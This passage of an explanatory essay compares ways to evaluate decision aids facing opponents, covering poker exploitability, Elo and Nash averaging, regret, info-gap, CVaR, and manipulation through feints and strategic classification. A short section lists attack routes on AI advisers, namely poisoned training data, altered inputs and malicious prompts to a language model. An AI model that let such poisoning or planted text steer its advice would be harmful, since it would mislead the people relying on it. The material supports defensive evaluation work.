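4. What remains splits into 24,570 separate parts of about four and a half minutes each. That is 76 days of work for one processor, but 72 processors can share it.

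The exploitability figure is exact, apart from rounding. Johanson and colleagues measure it in milliblinds per game, or thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet). A program that always folds has an exploitability of 750, and one that always raises has 3,698. A strong professional aims to win at least 50 milliblinds per game. Seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition ranged from 135 to 422, although several had looked almost equally good in play. Rockhopper, which finished first, had an exploitability of 300. It beat a rival with an exploitability of 135 by 3 milliblinds per game, and another with an exploitability of 399 by 9.

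Researchers could use this measure to tell how close a program was to perfect play. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of an article first published in 2015, describes a program called Cepheus that learned by playing against itself. At every decision point, Cepheus kept a running total of how much better each action would have done than its actual play, and it chose among the actions with positive totals in proportion to their size. After 1,579 rounds, which took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, its exploitability was 0.986, which left an opponent almost nothing to exploit.

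Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could detect the remaining flaw by playing. Someone who used the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over 61 million hands, bad luck would have about a 1-in-20 chance of lowering the player's average by at least 1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 big blinds, or about one milliblind. So even after a lifetime, the best possible opponent of Cepheus would have about a 1-in-20 chance of being behind.

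They then had older programs play Cepheus, which gives two measures of the same strategies in milliblinds per game.

| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than its predecessors did, yet it was by far the most exploitable program in the table. Its designers had solved a detailed model of the game in separate pieces, which improved its play but removed any guarantee about its worst-case losses. The match against Cepheus, a near-perfect opponent, did not expose this weakness because Cepheus plays a safe strategy that does not target its opponent's mistakes.

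The same effect is clearer in the patrol game. Against the ideal attacker, who strikes North two times in seven, "always South", "always North" and the 5/7 plan all lose the same amount, 2.86. An evaluator who tested them only against this attacker would find no difference between a plan with an exploitability of 7.14 and one with none. To find the flaw, evaluators need to test each plan against an opponent who responds to it. In games too large for the exact calculation, they can only search for such an opponent, and the strongest one they find gives a lower bound on the plan's exploitability.

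### Rating aids by playing them against each other

An organisation choosing among several aids often has only match results to go on. The usual way to turn these into a ranking is the Elo system, devised for chess. Each player i has a rating θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((θⱼ − θᵢ)/400)),

as *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) sets out. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, by more if the result was a surprise.

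A single rating per player can predict results only if skill is transitive, meaning that whoever beats B also beats everyone B beats. *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, by Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, gives an example of non-transitive skill, adapted here to three decision aids. Aid A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Each aid wins half its matches, so all three have the same Elo rating. The Elo formula therefore gives even odds for every match, although each result is nearly certain.

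Now suppose that the maker of C enters a second copy under another name, and every pair plays equally often. B has one more opponent it nearly always beats, and A has one more it nearly always loses to. The ratings settle with B about 90 points above the two copies of C, and A about 90 points below them. According to the formula, B should now beat A 74% of the time, but it still wins only 1% of the time. B has moved to the top of the table without improving, and B's maker could have arranged this by entering the copy himself.

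Cycles also occur among real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at results for the Go program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one with a network that judges positions and one with a network that proposes moves. The position-judging version beat the move-proposing one 70% of the time, the move-proposing one beat Zen almost always, and Zen beat the position-judging one 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When Balduzzi and colleagues added numbers to Elo that describe how each player's style interacts with the others', the ratings gave the right favourite in all three.

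Their other proposal, Nash averaging, applies the minimax idea to the results table itself.

1. Turn each win rate into log-odds, so that 99% becomes about 4.6, an even match 0, and 1% about −4.6.
2. Treat the table as a zero-sum game in which two players each pick an aid and the payoff is the log-odds of one aid beating the other.
3. Find the equilibrium mix of aids. If there are several, take the most evenly spread.
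4. Rate each aid by its average log-odds against that mix.

With A, B and C, the equilibrium gives each aid a weight of one third. A's rating is (0 + 4.6 − 4.6)/3 = 0, and B and C also get 0. When the copy of C enters, the two copies split C's weight into one sixth each, and every rating stays at 0. Adding an aid that loses to all three also changes nothing, because the equilibrium gives it no weight, so beating it doesn't raise an aid's rating. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to programs playing Atari video games, human players tied with the best programs, which cast doubt on claims that machines had surpassed people across the whole set of games.

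The table can show only that the three aids tie, which is little help to someone who has to buy one. Which of them is best depends on the opponent the buyer will face.

More recent methods try to extend this protection against duplicates. One approach treats evaluation as an election. In an example from *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, each of 57 Atari games is treated as a voter that ranks the programs by their scores. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that voting rules can ignore copies of a candidate (a program) but not copies of a voter (a test), because more votes are supposed to carry more weight in an election. This is a weakness when outsiders supply the tests. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare language models, anyone can submit any number of similar prompts that suit a favourite model.

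Nash averaging handles duplicates on both sides, but only in two-player zero-sum games. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit. In their method, a hypothetical coordinator draws a choice for every player at once. The method finds the distribution of draws that leaves players the least to gain by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed strategy. Each strategy's rating is what a player would gain by switching to it. This gain is never more than zero, and the strategies that rank highest are those a player would lose the least by switching to. Marris and colleagues applied the method to results from August 2024 on 18 language-model tasks, as a game between two models and a third player who picks tasks that separate them. Four models tied for first, each strong on different tasks, while Elo produced nearly the same order as a plain average.

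Like a match against Cepheus, though, these ratings don't show how exploitable an aid is. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, Marris and colleagues added the equilibrium mix as a fourth strategy. A plain average ranked it third of the four, even though it was the only strategy no opponent could exploit. Deviation ratings raised it only to a tie with rock, paper and scissors. A rating based on play within a fixed pool measures how an aid fares against that pool, but an attacker may use a strategy outside it.

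### Is the guarantee too pessimistic?

The most common complaint about the worst-case standard is that most opponents are far less effective than it assumes. Against the attacker who struck South thirty times, the 5/7 plan lost about 86 and "always South" lost nothing. In poker, Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win as much as a program's exploitability figure without already knowing its whole strategy. PULPO, one of the 2010 programs, was deliberately designed to win more from weak players despite a high exploitability of 399. It won the competition's event for total winnings.

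Defenders of the standard reply that a safe plan can still profit from an opponent's mistakes. Cepheus does not model its opponents. Bowling and colleagues report its results against visitors to a public website over two years. They took the 821 usernames with at least 500 games and used half of each player's games to sort the players into five groups by skill. They measured the results on the other half, so that lucky players would not be mistaken for strong ones. Cepheus won 225 milliblinds a game from the weakest group and 87 from the strongest, both well above the professional's target of 50. The visitors may not have tried as hard as people playing for money, and a program built to exploit them could have won more.

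How well this reply holds depends on which mistakes the opponent can make. In the patrol game, the defender using the 5/7 plan loses 2.86 whichever site is attacked, so the attacker cannot make a mistake that helps the defender. If there were also an unguarded shed where an attack did damage of 1, an attacker who chose it would reduce the defender's loss by 1.86 without the defender changing the plan. Poker players can make many mistakes of this kind.

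A defender can also set a limit on exploitability. Suppose he thinks the attacker will probably keep striking South but refuses to risk an average loss above 4 per attack. He can meet that limit by guarding North with probability 0.6. His average loss is then 4 per attack on North and 2.4 per attack on South. Over the thirty attacks on South, he would lose 72 on average instead of about 86. He also knows in advance that if he is wrong about the attacker, his average loss per attack will exceed the guarantee by at most 1.14.

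### More players and wrong payoffs

The minimax theorem covers two players with exactly opposed interests, and much of what it guarantees no longer holds with a third player. Suppose two agencies each send a patrol to guard either North or South. In one equilibrium the first agency guards North and the second guards South, and in another they swap. Either equilibrium stops every attack. But if each agency's aid works from a different equilibrium, both patrols may go to North and leave South open. Such a mismatch does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game, because a player's strategy from any equilibrium guarantees that player at least the value of the game. With more players, an equilibrium strategy does not come with this guarantee, and even approximating an equilibrium becomes computationally hard, as Li and colleagues explain.

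Some of the guarantee can be recovered in games with more than two players. Li and colleagues describe an extension of the minimax theorem to zero-sum games on a network, in which each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate contests with neighbours. A defender facing several attackers can also assume that they act as one, which reduces the game to two players and gives a safe but pessimistic bound. Good play is sometimes possible without a guarantee. Pluribus, a poker program, beat leading professionals in six-player no-limit hold'em, where the two-player theorem does not apply, though those results leave open what weaknesses a determined opponent might find.

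Errors in the payoffs are a problem even with two players. The rules of poker fix the payoffs, but outside games like it somebody has to estimate them. Allen, Hernandez and Alomair (2020), in *Optimal Off-line Experimentation for Games*, point out that if each side has ten or more options, there are hundreds of payoffs to estimate, and the war games and test ranges this requires can cost billions of dollars. They propose that the analyst estimate all the payoffs roughly, find the candidate equilibria, and then test further only the combinations of actions that could confirm or rule them out, stopping when better estimates could no longer add much to expected utility. In a simulated cybersecurity contest, this took half as many runs as testing every combination.

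In a zero-sum game, a modest error in the estimated losses does modest harm. Suppose the defender really loses 8, not 4, from an unguarded attack on South. The 5/7 plan then loses up to 5.71, while the correct plan, guarding North five times in nine, would lose 4.44, so the 5/7 plan's exploitability is 1.27 rather than the zero it seemed to have. In general, if no estimated loss is off by more than δ, a plan that is optimal for the estimates has a true exploitability of at most 2δ, because its worst-case loss and the value of the game can each be off by at most δ. The Stackelberg plan has no such protection against errors in the attacker's payoffs, as the jump from 2.04 to 4.90 showed.

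Johanson and colleagues examined poker strategies that their designers had computed with false payoffs, such as a 7% bonus for winning, to make them more aggressive. In the real game, these strategies were slightly less exploitable than the one computed with the true payoffs, at 227 and 228 against 235. They suggest that the false payoffs may have masked errors from solving a smaller version of the game, which lumped similar hands together because the full game was too large for these programs to solve.

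That simplification could do more harm than the payoffs. As the solving algorithm ran, its strategy became steadily harder to exploit in the small version, but in real poker its exploitability fell quickly at first and then slowly rose again. Finer versions of the game did produce safer strategies. Still, an aid's exploitability in its own simplified model is a poor substitute for its exploitability in the real game, so an evaluator should compute the best response in the most detailed version they can, as Johanson and colleagues did.

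## Judging by regret and tail loss across many plausible models

A defender who computes a guarantee has to trust the payoffs, and one who maximises expected utility also has to trust a forecast of the opponent. He may have little reason to trust the payoffs or the forecast if, for example, nobody has attacked this kind of site before and experts disagree widely about the damage an attack would do. For such cases, advocates of the third criterion ask how a plan does under every model that the evidence cannot rule out, rather than looking for the right model. A model here is a full set of assumptions, including how the opponent chooses and how much damage each outcome does.

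The approach grew partly out of arguments about combat simulations. In 1982, while a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, challenged colleagues who used such simulations to predict the coming war. Everyone knew what forces each side had, and the voyage left two months for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the use of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later answered that an imperfect model can still show under what conditions a plan fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend using models this way when the future is hard to predict.

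Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, reconstruct the main argument for the approach, which is that a plan that is optimal under one's best guess at the probabilities may be catastrophic under others that fit the evidence equally well. In the patrol game, the 5/7 plan loses 0.86 more per attack than "always South" if the forecast of 0.2 is right. That extra loss seems acceptable to a defender who cannot justify the forecast.

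### Maximin and minimax regret

The oldest rules for choosing without probabilities need only a table of results, with a row for each plan and a column for each model. Liu and Teytaud (2016), in *Scenario-based decision-making for power systems investment planning*, write R(k, s) for the reward from plan k in scenario s. Under Abraham Wald's maximin rule, the user picks the plan with the best worst result, which is the k that gives

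max over k of min over s of R(k, s).

Leonard Savage applied the same idea to regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in that scenario:

regret(k, s) = max over k′ of R(k′, s) − R(k, s).

Under the minimax regret rule, the user picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The difference from maximin matters when one scenario is bad whatever the user does, because that scenario can dominate a maximin comparison even if every plan has a small regret in it.

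In the patrol game, suppose the defender considers three models plausible, with the chance of an attack on North being 0.2, 0.5 or 1. At 0.2, "always South" does best, and "always North" has a regret of 1.2 because it loses that much more. The other figures are calculated the same way. The column for a chance of 0 is a fourth model that the defender might add.

| Plan | Regret at 0.2 | Regret at 0.5 | Regret at 1 | Largest of these three | Regret at 0 | Largest of all four |
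|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always South | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Always North | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 |
| North with probability 5/7 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Judged by largest regret, "always North" wins easily with three models. Adding the fourth raises its largest regret to 4, and the mixed plan wins. The result changed only because the list of models did, since the plans and the attacker are the same in both cases. Under maximin, the mixed plan wins both times, because "always North" can lose 3.2 with three models and 4 with four. But maximin also depends on the list. If the defender drops the models with chances of 0 and 0.2, "always North" never loses more than 2 and wins under either rule.

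Another weakness of regret is that it depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose the aid also offers an ambush at South, which stops any attack there and brings a gain worth 3, but leaves North open. If the chance of an attack at North is 0.2, the ambush has an expected loss of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, a small net gain. This raises every other plan's regret at 0.2 by 2.4. On the short list of models, the largest regret is now 3.6 for "always North" and 3.26 for the mixed plan, so the mixed plan ranks first. Adding the ambush reverses the order of these two plans, even though its own largest regret is 10 and no defender following the rule would choose it.

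### Doubtful payoffs

Liu and Teytaud object that both rules treat nature as an enemy who decides after the user. They study investment in electricity supply, where it is implausible that a country's investment in solar panels would lower the panels' technological limit. The objection is weaker when the user faces an attacker, who may well choose after the defender and in order to hurt him. But the attacker does not control everything the defender is unsure of, such as the value of South, which does not rise because the patrol is at North.

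Suppose the attacker will learn the defender's plan and respond to it, and an attack on South causes a loss of either 4 or 8 if South is unguarded. Only the attacker knows which.

| Chance of guarding North | Loss if South costs 4 | Loss if South costs 8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 2.86 | 5.71 | 1.27 |
| 5/9 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 1.59 |
| 0.644 | 3.56 | 5.15 | 0.71 |

Regret here is the same as exploitability in whichever game turns out to be real. A defender who follows maximin chooses the 5/9 plan, which treats the loss at South as certain to be 8. A defender who follows minimax regret guards North with probability 0.644 and is never more than 0.71 worse off than if he had known the true loss. The case for regret is stronger here than in the first table, because the calculation already includes the attacker's response and the models differ only in something the attacker cannot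 change.

### Robust decision making

The patrol game has one or two uncertain numbers, but a real problem may have dozens. Robust decision making, the method Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND, uses computers to search through the combinations of values those numbers could take.

1. The people involved agree on their goals, the plans open to them, the uncertain quantities and a model that connects these.
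2. A computer runs each plan through the model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions.
3. A statistical search, called scenario discovery, looks for a short description of the conditions under which a plan misses its goals.
4. Users compare how the plans do under those conditions and what each plan gives up elsewhere.
5. Analysts revise the plans and run the process again. The revised plans often specify an early action, a sign to watch for and a second action to take if the sign appears.

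Mogensen and Thorstad describe how Robalino and Lempert used the method in 2000 to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a combination of the two. The analysts used theory and data to set a range for each uncertain quantity, then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values to represent the rest. They compared the policies' regrets across the five quantities that mattered most. They also mapped how the choice of policy depended on the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large.

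In the patrol game, the method would vary the chance of an attack on North from 0 to 1 and record where each plan fails. If the goal is to lose no more than 3 per attack on average, "always South" fails above 0.3, "always North" fails below 0.25, and the mixed plan never fails. This is useful to a commander, who may know something about whether 0.3 is realistic. But if the goal is 2, the mixed plan fails at every probability, and "always North" succeeds from 0.5 up. Mogensen and Thorstad found no guidance in the method on how small regret must be, so presumably users set the threshold themselves.

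They do defend using a threshold rather than counting the models in which each plan comes out best. They treat each model as a voter. If 60% of voters prefer a combined policy and 40% prefer a tax, the combined policy wins. If someone then offers two versions of the combined policy, its supporters may split evenly, 30% for each, and the tax wins with 40%. The split does no harm when each model can approve every plan that meets the threshold. Counting only first choices would often cause this problem for an aid that generates many similar plans.

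The fifth step is harder to apply in a conflict, because the opponent may control the sign being watched. A city can decide when it needs higher walls by watching the sea level, which no opponent controls. But an attacker chooses when to attack North, so a defender who waits for those attacks before moving the patrol can be misled, and the first sign may come with a loss of 10.

### Info-gap analysis

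Info-gap analysis, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, starts with a best estimate and a requirement. The analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before each plan fails to meet the requirement, and prefers the plan that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the estimated chance of an attack on North is 0.2, and the defender can accept an average loss of up to 3.5. "Always South" stays within this limit if the true chance is at most 0.35, so the estimate can be too low by up to 0.15. "Always North" stays within it if the true chance is at least 0.125, so the estimate can be too high by up to 0.075. The mixed plan stays within it whatever the true chance is, so it is the most robust. But if the defender can accept a loss of only 2.5, the mixed plan and "always North" both exceed the limit even when the estimate is exactly right. "Always South" becomes the choice because it stays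 within the limit even if the estimate is too low by 0.05.

Under maximin, the analyst has to say which models are possible. Ben-Haim claims that info-gap lets an analyst choose a policy "without ever specifying how wrong the model actually is". Moshe Sniedovich, a persistent critic of info-gap, quotes this claim in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) and replies that the method is a form of Wald's maximin. The patrol game partly supports both views. For any given size of error, the analyst finds the worst loss that errors up to that size could cause, which is a maximin calculation. But the defender has to supply an acceptable loss instead of a range of models, and an organisation with a fixed budget may find that much easier.

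Sniedovich also argues in *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* that the method is inherently local. The analyst works outwards from the estimate and stops where the requirement fails. With a requirement of 2.5, the calculation for "always South" stops at a chance of 0.25, so it never includes the loss of 10 at a chance of 1. This is a serious fault when an opponent can learn the plan, because he will make the estimate as wrong as he can.

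Ben-Haim (2012) argues that a robust decision is sometimes also a good probabilistic bet. This is true of the mixed plan when the requirement is 3.5, because the plan meets the requirement whatever the chance of an attack on North, so no other plan can be more likely to succeed. The argument does not work for every robust choice. At the same requirement, "always South" tolerates a larger error than "always North", but it is a worse bet if the true chance of an attack on North is more likely to be above 0.35 than below 0.125.

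### The average, the worst case and the worst tenth

All these comparisons used average losses within each model, but a plan with a good average can still produce occasional disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad those disasters are by averaging the results over a stated worst share of cases, such as the worst 10%.

Under the 5/7 plan with a 0.2 chance of an attack on North, about 5.7% of attacks hit North unguarded and cause a loss of 10. Another 57% hit South unguarded and cause a loss of 4. The worst tenth of attacks therefore includes every loss of 10, and the rest are losses of 4, for an average loss of 7.43.

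| Plan | Average loss | CVaR over the worst 10% | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always South | 2.0 | 10 | 10 |
| North with probability 5/7 | 2.86 | 7.43 | 10 |
| Always North | 3.2 | 4 | 4 |

The average and CVaR rank the plans in opposite orders. An analyst who looked only at the average would miss that "always South" loses 10 in one attack out of five. The largest single loss is the same for "always South" and the mixed plan, but it occurs less than a third as often under the mixed plan, and CVaR reflects that difference. CVaR also misses some differences, since "always South" would have the same CVaR of 10 whether one attack in ten fell on North or all of them did. Unlike maximin, CVaR needs probabilities, because an analyst cannot find the worst tenth of cases without knowing how common each case is.

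*Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Harikumar and colleagues, July 2026) reports all three measures for an aid that helps a physician choose a treatment. Before recommending one, the aid picks which earlier patients' results the physician should look up, since each look-up takes time. A statistical model predicts how the new patient would do under each treatment. The aid then lets some of the patient's measurements vary by up to ε and finds the lowest predicted result for each treatment. The robust choice is the treatment whose lowest result is highest. The aid picks the earlier patient's record that should most reduce its uncertainty about the robust choice. The researchers use an imaginary adversary to represent influences that the model leaves out.

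They compared this aid with five other ways of picking records:

- at random;
- where the model's prediction is least certain;
- where a record should reveal most about outcomes in general;
- where it should reveal most about the new patient's outcome;
- where it should reveal most about which treatment is best if the measurements are exactly right.

The main simulation had three treatments. Results varied smoothly with the patient's measurement for one and erratically for the other two. The researchers scored each method on 500 test patients, using 5,000 samples with altered measurements.

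The robust aid had the best average, worst case and CVaR over the worst 10% when ε was 0.3 or 0.5, but its lead was slight when ε was 0.1. The fifth rival's results collapsed at 0.3 because it had chosen treatments that were best only if the measurements were exactly right. With unaltered measurements, though, that rival was the most accurate and most confident method, so an evaluator who measured only accuracy would have chosen it.

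The robust aid won on all three measures, so its lead did not come only from avoiding a few disasters at the expense of ordinary cases. The average alone could not have shown this. The worst-case score uses only the poorest result for each patient, which a single altered sample can decide, whereas CVaR shows whether poor results extend over a tenth of the samples. The researchers averaged the worst-case results across patients, so terrible advice for one patient might not be noticeable in the score.

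Another test used records of people with knee osteoarthritis, where the decision was when to schedule a follow-up and the altered measurement was body mass index. With ε at 0.7, the robust aid matched or beat its rivals. With ε at 20, it did worse than several of them, even on the worst case and CVaR, because guarding against such large changes made its advice too cautious. The results for altered patients came from a fitted linear model, not real patients, so this part of the study is weaker evidence than the use of medical records suggests, but it does show that guarding against overly large changes can make an aid less robust.

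### Choosing the models

The choice of ε raises the main objection to the third criterion. The analyst gave up probabilities because he could not justify them, but he may be no better able to justify the set of models he has to choose instead. Leaving a model out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

Studies of water planning show that robustness results can depend on the scenarios chosen. Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?*, tested how vulnerable water users in the Upper Colorado River Basin were to shortages under several sets of scenarios, and the users' robustness rankings differed between sets. According to the science magazine Eos, the test covered hundreds of holders of water rights, and assumptions about the ranges of uncertain factors and the correlations among them can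 influence which policies seem most robust. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that robust solutions to a reservoir problem in Tanzania differed in important ways depending on the group of climate scenarios used to search for them. The measure of robustness also matters, and McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, set out the conditions under which different measures agree or disagree.

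Mogensen and Thorstad take the objection further. An analyst who says that one plan does well in more models than another needs some way to measure how large a group of models is. Counting each model equally looks like giving them all the same probability. Savage argued that anyone who assigns probabilities to models has thereby assigned them to events. A defender who gives equal weight to chances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 believes, in effect, that the chance of an attack on North is 0.57. He could put that number into the expected utility formula instead of using a robustness criterion.

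Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the whole set of probability distributions describes a single opinion, rather than rival candidates for the truth. When the evidence is vague, even a perfect reasoner might not settle on one probability. Measuring part of the set would then not mean estimating how likely the truth is to lie there. They are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because advocates of robust decision making often describe the probabilities as unknown, which implies that a correct one exists. The reply is weaker still when the analyst counts possible futures, since exactly one of those will happen.

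Supporters of these methods answer that maximin and minimax regret do not count models, so they require only a judgement about what is possible, which is usually easier than judging how likely it is. Analysts can also choose the set systematically. Eker and Kwakkel (2018) selected scenarios for policy relevance and diversity, and found more robust strategies than a search based on a single reference scenario did. Robust decision making also includes a search for counterexamples among the combinations left out of the first round. Lempert and his colleagues have said that the method reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for the people who have to decide, and does not itself determine the best strategy. On this view, the useful result for the patrol game is the threshold of 2/7 for preferring "always South", which a defender can discuss without first agreeing on a list of models.

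This answer defends the method well as a way to find a plan's weaknesses. It is less useful to an evaluator who wants to grade aids by their largest regret, because he still needs a fixed list of models, and whoever writes the list can favour one aid over another.

An opponent's possible moves limit which models the evaluator can leave out. The attacker in the patrol game can strike North every time or South every time, so an evaluator needs evidence that he won't do one of these before excluding it. With both included, minimax regret leads to the 5/7 plan even if the defender can guard North with any probability, and that plan also gives the best guarantee. A less cautious approach is to build the set of models around what the defender knows about a particular opponent. Keith (2019), in *Operational Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, did this for a simulated problem that combined cyber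 and air defence. He looked for plans that would exploit an opponent's limited reasoning while allowing for errors in the model of that opponent, and they were effective when the opponent's reasoning was in fact limited.

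## Judging by resistance to manipulation

The first three criteria judge a plan by its results once the defender has adopted it. An opponent who can influence the aid can get the defender to adopt a worse plan, so he does not need to find a weakness in the original. Security engineers therefore ask how easily someone could change the aid's advice.

Much of what a defender knows about an attacker comes from watching him, so the attacker supplies part of the aid's data. An aid that learns quickly from this data will forecast an honest opponent better, but a dishonest one can also mislead it sooner. The user may not notice, because the aid has a good record and its recommendations look normal. An exploitability of zero for today's plan gives little assurance when tomorrow's plan depends on what the attacker does today.

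### What the attacker can know, change and spend

A threat model specifies what attackers know, what they can change and what resources they have. Evaluators need one because no aid could resist an attacker who could rewrite its output at will. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, use cryptography as their example of a properly specified threat model. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the encryption method and lacks only the secret key, and they state how much computing the attacker can do. Cárdenas and Baras call a system secure if it meets its stated standard against every attacker the threat model allows. They advise designers to make few assumptions, because an attacker will begin by violating them.

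The threat model should also state what the attacker wants. Some attackers want the aid to perform as badly as possible, but a smuggler only wants his own container to get through. An evaluator who looked only at average performance would miss his success, because the aid could still give excellent advice about all the other containers.

Attackers can reach the advice by four main routes:

- They can put false or misleading examples into the data from which the aid learns.
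- They can alter what the aid receives at the time of use, such as a sensor reading.
- They can change their own measured characteristics, so that the aid receives accurate measurements that no longer mean what they used to.
- If the adviser is a language model, they can put text in front of it, including arguments against its advice.

Carnegie Mellon University's *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides on security analysis, lists poisoned training data, altered inputs and malicious prompts as vulnerabilities that older computer-controlled machinery did not have. An attacker needs access to a sensor or its connection to the aid to alter a reading, but he can supply misleading training data just by choosing where to attack.

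### A feint in the patrol game

Suppose the aid first recommends the 5/7 plan and learns from each attack. After ten attacks in a row on South, it concludes that the chance of an attack on North is well below 2/7 and recommends "always South", as the attacker knows.

Under the 5/7 plan, an attack does the same 2.86 damage at either site, so the attacker loses nothing by striking South ten times to mislead the aid. Once the patrol has moved, he strikes North and does 10 damage. His eleven attacks do 38.6 damage in total, compared with 31.4 if the defender had kept the plan.

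If the aid returns to the 5/7 plan after the strike on North, the attacker can start again, and he averages 3.51 per attack for as long as the cycle lasts. Making the aid wait for more evidence reduces his average but doesn't remove his incentive to manipulate it. If it waits for thirty attacks on South, he still averages 3.09.

If a strike on South left the attacker 1 worse off than a strike on North, he would lose 10 by making ten feints and gain only 7.14, so he would not make them. An aid that waited for ten attacks before switching would then be protected, but the attacker could still gain by feinting against one that switched after five.

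A defender who cannot rely on such a cost can limit how far the aid may change the plan. If the patrol must guard North with probability at least 0.6, the strike on North does 4 damage on average, and the attacker gains 1.14 from the feint instead of 7.14. This is the limit on exploitability from the worst-case standard, and the defender gives up the same amount of protection under it when the attacker really does strike South out of habit.

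Researchers have studied the same trick in Stackelberg games where the defender's algorithm learns the attacker's payoffs from his responses. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) criticises such algorithms for assuming that the attacker responds truthfully. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) analyses an attacker who imitates a different type of attacker. In the patrol game, an attacker who finds both sites equally easy could act as if North took extra effort worth 3. The aid would then recommend guarding North with probability 0.51, and a strike there would do 4.90 damage. He would do even better by acting as if the extra effort were worth more than 10, because the aid would then leave North open.

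*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that in various versions of this interaction the player who moves second, here the attacker, can always compute the best, or nearly the best, payoffs to fake. The proof does not establish how often real attackers try this.

### When people adjust what the aid measures

Someone who knows how an aid scores people can change the things it measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well the children do at school. If a school used this number to choose students, parents who knew about it could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

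Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game between a jury, which publishes a rule f, and a contestant, who sees the rule and may then change his features from x to y at a cost of c(x, y). The rule gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y).

The jury wants its decision after any change to match the correct decision for the contestant's original features. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to the contestant, so he will change his features to gain acceptance if doing so costs less than 2.

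Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.05. If the school asks for more than 100 books, every family with more than 61 will qualify, buying books if necessary. If it asks for at least 140, a family with 100 would have to spend 2 to qualify and doesn't, while a family with 101 would have to spend 1.95 and does. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted, but many of their parents have to buy useless books. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) counts the effort required of qualified people as a separate burden of the rule, which an evaluator who looks only at the school's accuracy would miss.

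The school and a good applicant both gain from an admission, so these parents are not opponents in the way a saboteur is. A fraudster who adjusts his transactions to pass a screening aid makes the same calculation as the parents, but his interests conflict with the user's.

Raising the threshold works neatly because the cost of books is what Hardt and colleagues call separable. It has the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)},

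so the contestant pays the difference between a price for where he ends up and a credit for where he started. For costs of this kind, they give a fast algorithm whose accuracy comes as close as desired to the best possible. For general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because between any two sets of features, the change in at least one direction has to be free. Throwing books away is free, but moving between two school districts costs money both ways. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) accepts that the best rule overall is out of reach and also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

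Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site that recommends places. They assumed that a spammer would lose income by removing a web address or phone number but could change the number of words with little loss. They then simulated how spammers would respond to their method and to a standard classifier. Their method was more accurate even with a small amount of gaming, and even when its assumptions about the spammers' losses were substantially wrong. Hardt and colleagues call the figures for these losses rather arbitrary, and no real spammer took part, so the test is better evidence that the method tolerates wrong assumptions than that it would reach any particular level of accuracy.

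Hardt and colleagues argue against relying on a secret rule, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good performance.

Gaming also complicates the calculation of regret, because people would have sent in different applications under a different rule. An evaluator therefore can't reliably count that rule's errors by applying it to last year's applications. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead uses Stackelberg regret, which compares the rules actually used with the best single rule, allowing for how the same people would have responded to it.

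### Measuring the effect of an attack

Evaluators use several measures, because each one leaves something out.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Performance without attack | Average result on genuine inputs |
| Performance under attack | Average result when an attacker does what the threat model allows |
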